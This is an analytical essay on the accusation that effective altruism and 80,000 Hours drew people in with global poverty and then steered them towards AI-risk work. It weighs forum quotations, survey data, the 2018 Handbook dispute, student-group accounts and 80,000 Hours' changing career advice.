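# The bait-and-switch critique of 80,000 Hours and effective altruism outreach

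## Where the accusation came from: poverty in public, AI risk in private, 2011–2017

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It grew largely out of GiveWell and Giving What We Can, two projects from 2007 that looked for the charities saving or improving the most lives per dollar. For years the public knew it mainly through malaria nets, deworming pills and the pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. The movement's website now describes a wider range of work. One of its introductory pages, *What are the best ways to help others?*, mentions global poverty, animal suffering, decision-making, and catastrophic risks from pandemics and AI. EA members call broad problems such as these cause areas.

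80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good, and takes its name from the number of hours in a typical career. William MacAskill, then a philosophy graduate student at Oxford writing under the surname Crouch, founded it in 2011 with another Oxford student, Benjamin Todd. They first called it High Impact Careers. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, traces the new name to a discussion on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. 80,000 Hours was known early on for promoting "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. In February 2012 MacAskill and three colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which included 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. CEA later ran EA conferences, supported local groups and published introductory materials.

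Over the following years, some people who had joined to fight poverty noticed that many leading figures gave higher priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The existential risk that came to matter most in EA was from advanced AI. The argument for putting existential risk first often rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Critics call the shift from malaria nets to AI a bait and switch, after shops that advertise one thing and sell another. Defenders answer that EA asks people to be cause-impartial, choosing a cause by how much good they can do in it and not by prior attachment, so they shouldn't be surprised if they end up with a cause they didn't expect.

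The phrase "bait-and-switch" covers several accusations that need different evidence. The concealment charge is that leaders deliberately hid their real priority, AI risk, behind global poverty. To establish it, a critic has to show both what the leaders believed at the time and that they chose to keep it from the public. The representation charge is that materials presented as EA's give the priorities of a few organisations as those of the whole movement. A critic can test this without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing the contents of a handbook, say, with what people in the movement think and checking how the publisher labelled it. The steering charge is that advisers and group organisers who seem open-minded push people towards a career chosen in advance. The evidence for this has to come from the advice itself or from people who received it, such as the group organiser Sam Hilton.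 What people wrote between 2011 and 2017 bears mostly on the concealment charge.

### What people wrote at the time

Critics point to an exchange on Felicifia from 22 June 2011, which Gleiberman reproduces. A poster called utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, was telling a high-school student about High Impact Careers. Utilitymonster wrote that Giving What We Can was explicitly about poverty but High Impact Careers was not, and that the "hardcore members" of Giving What We Can were very interested in existential risk, as were perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the general membership. The student objected that High Impact Careers always seemed to talk about "lives saved". Utilitymonster replied that this was exactly the right thing to do, and that the organisation should keep to that language "with their public face" and leave existential risk for its most committed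 members to learn about. Utilitymonster added that resources could go to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity came up.

This is the most damaging quotation from these years because it recommends the practice that critics allege. Gleiberman does not name the commenter but finds their claimed leadership role credible, since MacAskill and other well-known members used the same forum and never disputed it. Still, the comment is one Giving What We Can leader's opinion of how a sister organisation should talk. The exchange does not show that MacAskill or Todd had decided on such a policy.

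Utilitymonster's priorities were also less fixed than the quotation suggests. In June 2012 Pat, a Felicifia member, asked in *Why people give to developing-world charities* (Pat, 2012) why so many people in the movement gave to poverty charities when animals and future people are far more numerous. Pat considered a public-image argument, that poverty is easier to promote, so perhaps the movement should start with it and turn to less familiar causes later. Utilitymonster, now disclosing an affiliation with CEA, argued that malaria nets and deworming might be a strong choice even for the far future, because healthier people contribute more to the economy and the gains compound. Utilitymonster still leaned towards existential risk, but worried about giving too much weight to long shots. Somebody who saw poverty only as bait would have had little reason to defend it at such length to fellow utilitarians.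 But the thread also shows that people were openly discussing the public-image argument by then.

MacAskill made two remarks of his own that year, which the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt dates in the 2024 Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. On 4 June he wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and that the arguments for existential risk often convince them later. On 10 November he wrote on LessWrong, a forum about rationality with a strong interest in AI, that if you take those arguments seriously, existential risk mitigation dwarfs poverty relief. He added that saving a life in the developing world is still a good thing to do.

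MacAskill made the November remark while asking LessWrong readers to donate to Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, after one of them had objected that most of the money these groups moved went to poverty and animals. He had a reason to play up existential risk to that audience, much as he had a reason to play up poverty in newspapers. But he also reported that in a sample of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, 61 per cent planned to donate to global poverty and 34 per cent to existential risk. And he said outright that 80,000 Hours, unlike Giving What We Can, was open to any plausibly high-impact cause.

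Eliezer Yudkowsky was blunter. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk and which Gleiberman counts among EA's key organisations, but he held no post at CEA or 80,000 Hours. In 2013 he commented on *A critique of effective altruism* (Kuhn 2013), an essay by the organiser of an EA student group at Harvard. Kuhn argued that GiveWell recommended global health charities because that was where the data were, and that existential risk might well be a better cause. Yudkowsky replied that he valued the rest of EA only insofar as it raised visibility and eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". In the same thread, one reader called his reasoning a terrible argument, and another doubted that anybody could predict the far future well enough to act on it.

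Two years later Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that "xrisk cannot be the public face of EA", because sending money to Africa is the only EA cause that strikes outsiders as obviously good. He was replying to a post in which Robert Wiblin, who led CEA from 2013 to 2015, had asked people focused on existential risk to be more polite. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held no post in an EA organisation, expressed a similar view that year, writing that even people who supported AI risk charities, as he did, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

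In the debate Alexander was describing, other people wanted the movement to distance itself from AI risk altogether, so the connection was already public. That year the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an EA conference in San Francisco and complained in Vox that a movement about global poverty was turning into one about AI research. Not everyone on the AI side favoured the quiet approach. Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, said in 2016 that he was not sure malaria nets were the right public face, and suggested subjects in between, such as biosecurity.

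### Gleiberman's study and Weiss-Blatt's article

Most of these quotations reached a wider public through Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman observed EA's online community for four years without taking part, collected over 12,000 online texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia. Others came from organisations' websites, personal blogs, grant databases and deleted pages recovered from web archives. Gleiberman interviewed nobody, reasoning that CEA coaches members on how to talk to outsiders and that people are more candid on their own forums.

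Gleiberman argues that two versions of EA have existed side by side since the beginning. Public-facing EA, found in newspapers, talks and popular books, concerned poverty and well-tested charities, while core EA, found mainly on the forums, concerned AI and existential risk. Both used the same vocabulary, but with different meanings. In public-facing EA, for instance, "impartiality" meant caring about people in distant countries as much as about one's neighbours, whereas in core EA it meant caring about people millions of years from now. According to Gleiberman, this shared vocabulary let organisers lead recruits from the first version to the second in small steps. On this account, the movement's apparent turn to longtermism around 2022 was only a change in what leaders emphasised in public.

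Gleiberman also supports this with biographical details. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can and CEA, had the idea for Giving What We Can while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre run by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and has said that Bostrom introduced him to existential risk in 2003. Nick Beckstead, another co-founder of CEA, was writing about existential risk for his doctorate in 2011 while telling reporters about his commitment to fighting poverty. These details show that some of the founders were interested in existential risk early on, but they are weaker evidence that the founders secretly ranked it above poverty. A person can study one problem and give money to another, and Beckstead was speaking to those reporters as head of a chapter of Giving What We Can, whose pledge was about poverty.

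Gleiberman grants that longtermists hold their view out of conviction and that everyone working in EA sincerely believes they are doing good. This is fair to them, but it does not settle the concealment charge, because a person can sincerely think that AI is the biggest problem and still decide to talk about malaria.

Drawing on Gleiberman's dissertation, Weiss-Blatt made the much stronger claim in Techdirt that EA's founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Her evidence is largely forum quotations, and she changes the meaning of two of them when she draws her conclusion, though she prints fuller versions earlier in the article. She drops the opening "if" from MacAskill's remark about poverty, so it reads as a flat statement of his priorities. She presents Yudkowsky's "actual plot", which described what he personally cared about, as an admission about the whole movement.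 MacAskill is the only named founder of CEA she quotes. Both his comments describe how people's views tend to change, and neither contains a plan to deceive anyone.

### Testing the concealment charge

Parts of the charge hold up. Some influential people recommended leading with poverty because it was better for recruitment, and the popular material did so, including MacAskill's columns for the news site Quartz and his book *Doing Good Better* (2015). Gleiberman quotes the effective altruist blogger Ozy Brennan, who complained in 2017 that much introductory material used poverty examples even when the writer donated only to MIRI. Jonas Vollmer, who helped lead the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, admitted in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

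The charge is difficult to sustain, at least against 80,000 Hours, because the organisation published so much about existential risk. Gleiberman's own notes list material on existential risk and the long-run future from the website's first years: a 2011 post on the best causes, a 2012 page about the Future of Humanity Institute, a 2012 interview about existential risk research at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), and a 2013 essay by Todd on the importance of future generations. A review of careers in AI risk research followed in 2015, and from 2016 on, 80,000 Hours openly put AI risk at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. Newcomers went to this website for career advice, so it fits poorly with the theory that EA wrote about poverty for the public and about AI for insiders. Even in *Why Global Poverty?*, an undated talk to an EA audience advocating poverty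 work, the speaker named existential risk and animal suffering among the main candidates for a more pressing cause.

Gleiberman argues that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", which is partly true. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, recalled that the outward-facing materials were largely about poverty and that notes on AI safety appeared in much less prominent places. A newcomer who read one book and a few newspaper articles could easily have missed the subject. But "concealment" is the wrong word for a view that an organisation prints on its own website. The poverty work was also real, and people who came to fund malaria nets could do so. By MacAskill's figures, Giving What We Can had moved $1.7 million to recommended development charities by March 2012.

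A rival explanation is that people changed their minds. MacAskill has said that improving the lives of unknown future people did not move him at first, and that he took a long time to accept longtermism. Ordinary members tell similar stories, and later surveys also found movement from poverty towards AI. One member whom Gleiberman quotes needed several years to accept the case for existential risk and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". This explanation fits many members better than it fits the leadership, since Ord, Beckstead and Wiblin all took an interest in existential risk before CEA existed. MacAskill's case is less clear. He wrote in 2022 that he had tried to make the argument for longtermism that would have convinced him a decade earlier, yet by late 2012 he was already explaining to LessWrong how existential risk could matter far more than poverty. He may have understood the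 argument for years before he fully accepted it, or his later account may oversimplify how his views changed.

Forum quotations cannot settle which reading is right, because they show who held an idea and when, but not how common it was. Gleiberman does not count how many of the 4,836 texts advised discretion about AI and how many advised openness. The study gave priority to posts by leaders and core members and to discussions of how to communicate EA, which is a sensible way to learn how insiders think about messaging but also tends to turn up a lot of talk about strategy. To show that an organisation intended to conceal something, one would want minutes, instructions to writers, or testimony from staff who had to leave AI out of an article. Neither Gleiberman nor Weiss-Blatt provides such evidence from the early years of 80,000 Hours or CEA. CEA's funnel model, in which newcomers move towards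 a committed core, comes closest, but it dates from 2018, two years after 80,000 Hours had publicly put AI first.

A more moderate criticism came from inside the movement. In 2017 the philosopher Michael Plant wrote on the EA Forum about a "marketing gap" between what EA organisations presented the movement as being about and what they themselves thought it should be about. Such a gap can open without anyone intending it, for example if staff change their views before they update their public materials. Plant wanted the organisations to close the gap through "moral inclusivity", meaning welcoming and representing the various ways of doing the most good that thoughtful, dedicated people had proposed. He expected this to reduce groupthink and infighting and make the movement larger.

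The problem with this remedy is that cause-impartial people have no duty to give every cause equal space. An organisation that has concluded that AI risk matters most can reasonably ask why it should promote causes it thinks less important. One reply is that it owes something to the people it has already attracted. Oliver Habryka, who helped manage an EA fund for long-term causes, conceded in 2021 that his main reason for not wanting EA to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. An organisation can also close the gap between its marketing and its beliefs by changing its marketing. By 2022 Plant thought 80,000 Hours had partly done this by becoming much more openly longtermist, which made it more transparent but no more inclusive.

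## Introductory materials and student groups, 2018–2023

CEA announced its funnel model to its mailing list in *CEA update, May 2018*. The Centre for Effective Altruism, in *The Funnel Model* (2018), started from the sales funnel that businesses use: many people take an interest in a product, some of them read more about it, fewer buy it, and a few become regular customers. A companion piece, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Concentric Circles model*, defines six levels of engagement:

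- The audience has not yet engaged with EA but might be partial to it.
- Followers have spent a couple of hours on the ideas and find them plausible.
- Participants have spent a couple of days and want to act.
- Contributors have put in weeks or months and will make significant sacrifices.
- Core members have devoted most of their resources and their careers to doing the most good.
- The leadership runs the major organisations or leads the movement's thinking.

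CEA matched its projects to the steps between these levels. For example, its newsletter served the outer steps, and its grants and one-to-one coaching helped contributors join the core, which was CEA's main focus.

CEA invited the charge of bait and switch by comparing its work to sales, especially if people at the wide end of the funnel hear about malaria and people at the narrow end work on AI. CEA added that it was not selling anything and that it wanted people at every stage to understand EA accurately. The levels also measure commitment regardless of cause, so someone who earns to give for malaria nets and keeps taking part in the community's discussions belongs to the core. But CEA also counted people as more engaged if they were more "favourable towards research from the community", so if that research favours AI, a sceptic ranks lower partly for disagreeing. Agarwalla and Khandelwal,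 who proposed an alternative on the EA Forum, observed that the later stages depend on what a person contributes to the movement's goals.

### Do people move from poverty to AI?

The EA Survey, which polls people in the movement every year or two, finds that priorities differ by level of engagement. Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. AI risk and global health tied for first place overall, with 35 and 30 per cent of respondents calling them a top priority. When asked to divide EA's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent respectively. Rethink Priorities, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, called engagement "by far the strongest predictor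 of priorities". Highly engaged respondents also favoured animal welfare more than less engaged respondents did, so engagement is not associated only with support for AI work.

The difference between highly engaged and less engaged respondents looks starker in the 2022 wave. According to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 47 per cent of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13 per cent only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent. The two waves used different measures, so we can't determine from these figures whether the gap has narrowed.

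They also don't show that anybody changed their mind. Suppose 100 people join, half for poverty and half for AI, and nobody switches. If 40 of the people who joined for poverty leave and only 10 of those who joined for AI do, 80 per cent of those who remain will favour AI. Critics of the funnel worry about this kind of selective dropout as much as about persuasion.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* comes closer to separating changes of mind from dropout, because it includes a question on whether people had changed cause since joining. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42 per cent had. Among switchers who named their original cause, 57 per cent had started with global poverty, and just over half of all switchers now favoured the long-term future. When respondents had to pick a single broad cause, 55 per cent of those who chose the long-term future had switched since joining, compared with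 16 per cent of those who chose poverty. Dropout alone cannot produce that pattern, since these people remember having had a different priority. Many members did change their minds, mostly in the direction that critics describe.

It is unknown how much of the overall gap this explains. The survey misses most people who have left, and Rethink Charity had no data following the same individuals over time. Rethink Charity also found that people who had received 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, other things being equal. But people who already leaned that way may have been more eager to apply for coaching, and the statistical model explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in people's choices. Changes of mind are also consistent with every side's account, because they can follow from hearing a good argument or from spending a weekend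 among confident friends.

### The second edition of the Effective Altruism Handbook

In May 2018, the same month as the funnel model, the Centre for Effective Altruism released the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, which was the clearest test of the representation charge. Max Dalton and Stefan Schubert compiled it from essays and conference talks. Dalton hoped it would become a reference point for newcomers and a summary that local groups could share.

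One reader counted the pages and reported on the EA Forum that AI took up 45.7 per cent of the sections on causes. Another, Catherine Low, noticed that the articles on animals and on global poverty each spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose that cause, often because the far future might matter more. The first reader thought any newcomer would conclude that EA had agreed on AI as the top priority. But only 16 per cent of EA Survey respondents at the time put AI first. Among respondents working full-time at non-profits, 11 per cent did, while 44 per cent chose poverty.

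A second commenter replied that having a non-profit job did not reliably show that someone worked full-time on EA, and instead counted staff at 17 organisations that posted updates in the EA newsletter. About 66 per cent worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22 per cent on global poverty and 12 per cent on animals. The commenter guessed that most of the first group worked on AI, which would make the 45 per cent of pages given to AI roughly proportionate, but doubted that a headcount should decide a handbook's contents.

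Others objected to whom the count left out. A person who joins Oxfam or a government aid department to do the most good will never appear in the EA newsletter, because such employers have no reason to send it updates. The count also omitted the Good Food Institute, which describes itself as founded on EA principles, and everyone who was earning to give. It did include CEA's own 15 staff, whose views were in dispute, and all 21 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that also supported poverty and animal work. Without those two organisations, the far-future share falls but is still about 58 per cent. The missing aid workers and donors matter more, but nobody knew how many there were.

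Whether the second edition gave AI too much space depends on whom a handbook should represent. It gave AI almost three times its share if the handbook should represent everyone who identifies with EA, but the proportions were about right if it should represent the staff of self-described EA organisations. The commenter who did the headcount preferred the second group because the commenter thought the most involved people had "better access to the balance of reason". A publisher may take that view, but then the book presents the conclusions of a particular group, and its title should make that clear. Several critics would have accepted the title "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism".

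Dalton apologised for his mistakes and for not consulting more widely. He explained that AI needed several articles because it was an unusual subject and easy to misunderstand. The pieces on animals, poverty and the long-term future all followed one template, which included reasons not to support the cause. The separate pieces on AI were mostly conference talks and had no such section, so the template weakened the case for poverty and animals much more than the case for AI. He promised a clearer label and new material, including research for GiveWell on deworming. CEA made the smaller changes but shelved the larger revision after a change of leadership, and could not give a release date.

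The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later took a view close to that of its critics. In *Mistakes we’ve made*, last updated in January 2024, CEA concedes that the book "ostensibly represented EA thinking as a whole" but gave the views of some CEA staff. CEA concluded that it should have changed either the contents or the presentation.

The Handbook is strong evidence for the representation charge. But because it was written for beginners, it is evidence against the concealment charge, as is 80,000 Hours' early website.

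### The 2022 list and Dalton's reply

Four years later, in an EA Forum discussion of whether EA had become "just longtermism", a commenter listed further cases. From late 2017 to early 2021, effectivealtruism.org, the movement's main introductory site, featured at least three articles on longtermist causes and one on animal welfare, but none on global poverty. The first round of EA Grants, a CEA funding programme, gave about 16 times as much to longtermist projects as to poverty and animal projects combined. CEA also paid organisers of local groups. After a year, it judged those grants mainly by how many group members had reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. Its list of priority areas was a somewhat broader version of 80,000 Hours' priority paths, which were mostly longtermist.

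The group grants are the most serious item because they bear on the charge that students are steered towards AI. An organiser whose funding depends on that measure has a reason to nudge students towards AI, even if nobody at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asks for it. The website is a clearer case of misrepresentation, and CEA has admitted that its reading list left out what was then the community's most popular cause.

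Michael Plant, who had written about the "marketing gap" in 2017, cited the introductory fellowship as another example. The fellowship is a course of readings and discussions, lasting several weeks, that introduces many students to EA. Three of its five sections on causes were about longtermism. Aaron Gertler, who had turned the curriculum into the Handbook's third edition while at CEA, replied that the first three weeks used mostly near-term examples, and that participants in the groups he led had discussed almost nothing else in those weeks. The commenter who had made the list responded that many of those early readings taught general principles, such as the need to prioritise, while the later ones argued for specific longtermist causes. Gertler counted three near-term sections, four longtermist ones if career choice is included, and one neutral one. He thought this was a real imbalance,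 but much smaller than the one in 2018.

Dalton, by then head of CEA, accepted that its work had contributed to the impression and that he had caused several of the mistakes himself. In many cases he regretted the "EA" label more than the project. He said the cases dated from around 2017–2018 and that CEA had since changed its criteria for group grants and closed EA Grants. The list's compiler disputed this, citing the fellowship and a "Leaders Forum" in late 2019 whose guests were heavily longtermist.

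Dalton also said that CEA now wanted its content to reflect the range of expert views on which causes matter most. His best guess was that 70 to 80 per cent of that content should be longtermist or about existential risk, but he admitted the data were poor. He had tried more than once to commission a survey of people who had spent over a year thinking openly about the question, and hoped somebody would still do it.

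Several people replied that such a survey would have selection bias. People who spend years comparing causes tend to find the answer hard and suspect that it is unusual, while people who heard of EA in 2013 and promptly started earning to give for poverty would hardly appear in the sample. Most paid jobs in the field were also at institutes with a longtermist outlook. One commenter argued that if such an institute hired 100 more researchers who shared its outlook, their agreement would add no more evidence than extra copies of the same newspaper. Dalton agreed that these biases were real but still preferred an imperfect survey to his staff's best guess.

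The rejoinder is persuasive about the exact number, but it doesn't show that the experts are wrong. A simpler weakness in Dalton's position was that a newcomer could not have guessed the intended proportions from CEA's strategy page. The list's compiler noted that the page opened with global poverty, factory farming and existential risk side by side, and one participant could not recall seeing the 70 to 80 per cent figure before. Printing the figure on that page would have answered much of the representation charge.

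### Student groups

University organisers applied these models to 18-year-olds. The EA Forum guide *A model of an EA group* describes a student group as a funnel. People leave it either through "leakage" or at the bottom, as deeply engaged individuals in high-impact careers. According to the guide, organisers should also make sure that members think very carefully about which actions would do the most good. The two aims can conflict, since a student who thinks carefully may decide to leave.

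In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), a student explained why they and several friends had stayed away from EA at university. Some organisers read their introductions from scripts and recorded conversation details in a contacts database without asking. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, if one existed. One of the student's friends, who had taken an EA fellowship at another university, called something "too EA" when it seemed to offer a free choice while "trying to push you in a specific direction".

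The writer mainly worried that organisers who measure success by the number of highly engaged members will spend their time on students who agree quickly and neglect those who argue, so that the movement slowly loses its critics. This is another form of the dropout mechanism, in which the less agreeable students leave. The evidence consists of a handful of personal stories, and one commenter rightly described the essay's two imaginary students, a sceptic who leaves and an aimless believer who stays, as speculation. An organiser in Cambridge did confirm hearing the word "cult" regularly. At one freshers' fair, colleagues had overheard it from about ten groups of three students, which the organiser estimated at 1 or 2 per cent of the people who passed.

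In August 2023 a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group published a more detailed account. Three months after getting involved in EA, the student flew to San Francisco for an EA conference and a retreat for longtermist organisers. Almost everyone at the retreat said that AI safety was the most important cause. The student went home believing this without having had time to check the arguments, but concluded some months later that they had been "duped".

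The student also admitted steering others. In the last week of a fellowship group, one of the five participants named climate change as the most pressing problem, two named global health and two named AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI. The student put time and resources into getting those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

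This is better evidence for the steering charge than anything in the public dispute over handbooks, because an organiser is describing their own conduct. It also shows that the steering happened after the course, when the organiser decided whom to encourage. Three of the five still preferred something other than AI after weeks of readings, so the course had not turned them all into longtermists. The account covers only one group, with some knowledge of others at selective American universities. The student suspected that it overstated how much facilitators influence people, and thought that those who become highly engaged mostly had similar views beforehand.

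### Three remedies

The mildest proposal is to name several causes early, so that people who join out of interest in malaria nets aren't surprised to hear about AI. The EA Hub, a website of resources for EA groups, was already advising organisers to do this in 2019. This is easy to do and directly addresses the surprise, but it doesn't change what organisers do after the course ends.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's current introductory programme, the October 2025 version of its eight-session *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, follows the advice in part. Staff tell participants at the start that people in EA disagree about how to divide resources between causes. They add that they tried to match the readings to the diversity of views in the movement, and that other people would have drawn up a different curriculum. Critics of the Handbook had asked for this kind of label. But the opening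 description gives global health and biosecurity as its examples of causes and does not name AI. Newcomers also still encounter poverty first, in a second session that is mostly about poverty and health. The readings cover air pollution in South Asia and lead poisoning, and in an exercise participants work out what a tenth of their lifetime income could achieve through GiveWell's recommended charities.

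In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), Neel Nanda argued that organisers should be much more direct. He wrote that at least a 1 per cent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within our lifetimes, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance for biological risks, would be enough to justify working on them, so introductions could skip the moral philosophy about future generations. Nanda worked on AI safety and did not really consider himself a longtermist.

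A pitch like this rules out a bait and switch, but it makes the representation problem worse. Commenters objected that it treated work on AI and pandemics as the whole of EA and left everyone else "out in the cold". Nanda called this fair. He replied that he thought most people who wrote pitches, designed fellowships and gave career advice were longtermists already trying to get more people into longtermist work, and that he was only suggesting a better way to do it. This is one insider's impression, but it is close to what critics had been alleging. He also recalled that global health had first attracted him to EA, perhaps because it seemed less weird.

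It is also doubtful whether the philosophy can be left out entirely. One commenter supposed that $100 billion would reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and counted only seven generations of 8 billion people. That comes to about $1,780 per life saved, compared with roughly $4,500 for a leading malaria programme. Given the uncertainty, these figures are close enough that someone who ignores the distant future might reasonably keep donating to malaria charities instead of changing career. Another commenter thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, which would bring the cost per life below $180 and restore much of Nanda's case.

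The third remedy is to give AI safety its own student groups. One person who replied to the Columbia account argued that AI safety should have its own movement, so that EA could go back to being about a question with several possible answers. Some feared that separate groups would talk to each other less, and others did not want to push out people who had come to AI through EA's own principles. The split was already partly under way. A 2022 guide to starting such groups counted 16 universities with substantial AI safety activities, and about 30 by that November, but existing EA groups ran many of these activities.

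Separate groups solve the problem only if they advertise what they teach. The same guide recommended a reading course on the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. It also suggested leaving the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to appear more mainstream. A computer science student who signed up because of that publicity could have much the same complaint as a student who joined EA because of its support for malaria nets.

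## 80,000 Hours' advice and its replies to critics, 2017–2024

Local EA groups usually sent newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice, and according to one EA Forum commenter in 2018, CEA officially advised organisers to emphasise 80,000 Hours heavily. Newcomers got different accounts of 80,000 Hours' priorities depending on when they arrived and whether they read its website or its book.

### The career guide, the key ideas page and the new guide

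From 2016 to 2019, 80,000 Hours built its website around a general career guide, which it also published as a book. In the guide, it advised young people to build "transferable career capital", meaning skills, credentials and connections that are useful in many jobs, and suggested consulting as one way to get them. The website also had a list of problems that had ranked AI risk first since 2016, rating it over a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. But 80,000 Hours staff acknowledged in *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) that the old book had contained nothing about which problems they considered most pressing, or why. Plant's complaint about a marketing gap was therefore accurate for anyone who read only the book.

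In their review of 2017, 80,000 Hours staff wrote that consulting and similar jobs were rarely the best start for someone focused on the organisation's top problems. They thought most such people should go straight into a "priority path", one of its most recommended careers, such as AI policy or technical AI safety research. But the guide on the website still promoted flexible skills. A forum user called lexande complained in *Towards better EA career advice* (2018) that a newcomer would read the guide and never find the newer view, which was buried in an annual report. 80,000 Hours apologised and added a note to the page that it thought it should have added a year earlier.

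In the same discussion, 80,000 Hours staff said the organisation could either give broad advice to a large share of graduates or find people to fill a small number of crucial jobs. They had chosen the narrower option because they thought it would do more good and because nobody else was doing it. They admitted that they had been narrowing their focus for several years and had not yet managed to tell the community properly. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) said it most wanted to advise the sort of person who had studied computer science at a leading university, had read about AI safety and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme. Staff worried that the career guide was too basic for such readers.

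80,000 Hours replaced it as the main introduction in April 2019 with a page called "key ideas". By the organisation's own summary, the page starts with ethical and big-picture views, then covers neglected global problems and the careers that address them, followed by general career strategy. The big-picture material included longtermism, so a careful reader could now see why AI came first. By November a forum user was accusing the organisation of "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". This was an exaggeration, since only two of the nine priority paths were directly about AI safety. But other paths, such as building the EA movement, could support AI work indirectly, and a staff member conceded that the page might make AI seem dominant.

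80,000 Hours brought back its general guide in 2023, with a trial release in May and a formal launch in September. In May it said it had decided in 2018 to give the old guide lower priority, but in September it gave the year as 2019. Both dates make sense, because staff were drafting the replacement in 2018 and readers saw it the following spring. 80,000 Hours brought the guide back because the key ideas page had reduced reading time more than staff expected. Its user survey also suggested that people who changed careers were more likely to have used the old guide.

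These results don't show that openness about longtermism drove readers away. The key ideas page also had a more serious tone and said less about finding a satisfying job. People who had already changed careers by the time of the survey may have discovered 80,000 Hours earlier, when the guide was still its main content.

The new guide was for people aged 18 to 24, most of whom knew little about EA. 80,000 Hours (2023) promised that it would be "more upfront" about existential risk. The chapter now called *The world's biggest problems* retraces how the staff changed their own minds. It begins with the gap between rich and poor countries and the success of cheap treatments for diarrhoea, and argues that a career in global health might achieve about 100 times as much as typical charitable work in a rich country. It then considers factory farming, future generations, pandemics and finally AI.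 Critics object to this progression from poverty to AI, but the chapter's introduction already mentions that AI might be an even bigger deal and links to the full list of problems.

### The April 2020 post

While the key ideas page was 80,000 Hours' main introduction, Benjamin Todd wrote on the EA Forum that the organisation would devote at least half of its effort to English-speaking people aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5 per cent or better chance of succeeding in a priority path. About 30 per cent would go to other ways of addressing current or potential priority problems. The current ones included AI, pandemics, nuclear security and extreme climate risks. The remaining 20 per cent would cover a wider range of jobs and causes. Staff did not intend to write new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare, though the old ones stayed online.

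The 20 per cent was an average across very different services. Someone interested in malaria could use the job board, which listed 110 global health jobs at the time, and listen to seven podcast interviews about international development. But they were unlikely to get personal advice, because advisers could speak to only about a fifth of applicants, and Todd expected almost all of those accepted to have a realistic chance in a priority path or something close to it. The organisation's two headhunters worked only on the priority problems.

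Todd added that this allocation was in line with the views of EA Forum members and other proxies for the community's "core". Critics of the Handbook had already disputed that standard. It mattered more for 80,000 Hours because, as Todd wrote, the latest EA survey showed that the organisation had become the biggest way people found out about and got involved in EA. In an earlier survey, a quarter of those who joined in 2018 had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, up from 9 per cent of those who joined in 2016. Todd acknowledged that the site was not the ideal introduction for everyone and asked other groups to fill the gaps. One commenter thought the biggest problem was that nobody else was introducing people to EA on a large scale.

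The post answered a criticism that 80,000 Hours had already accepted. *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), which 80,000 Hours published that February, included a complaint that the organization should give more support to people not mainly focused on the long-term future. 80,000 Hours later wrote on its public page of mistakes that it should have explained its limits sooner, because people assumed it would cover all EA career advice. Staff had drafted the post earlier but failed to give it enough priority.

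### Hilton's complaint and Todd's reply

Sam Hilton, who had organised EA groups, wrote the most substantial response to 80,000 Hours. Hilton praised the organisation but described several problems from a few years earlier. One person had drifted away from EA because it seemed to be all about the long-term future, and cited 80,000 Hours as evidence. Another, who wanted career coaching, had "read between the lines and pretended to be super interested in AI". Some people worried that the community was inviting them to work out how to do good when it had already settled on the answer. Hilton's own career coach seemed to have "a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI".

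Todd sympathised with people who had experienced a bait and switch, and said this was one reason 80,000 Hours had been much more open about its views on the key ideas page. But he resisted Hilton's request for more work on other causes. He argued that if the staff promoted causes they did not consider top priorities, readers would reasonably draw the wrong conclusions about what the staff valued, which would create the problem Hilton described. He also thought that constantly reminding readers that their cause ranked lower would demoralise them. He preferred to leave advice about global poverty to people who put global poverty first.

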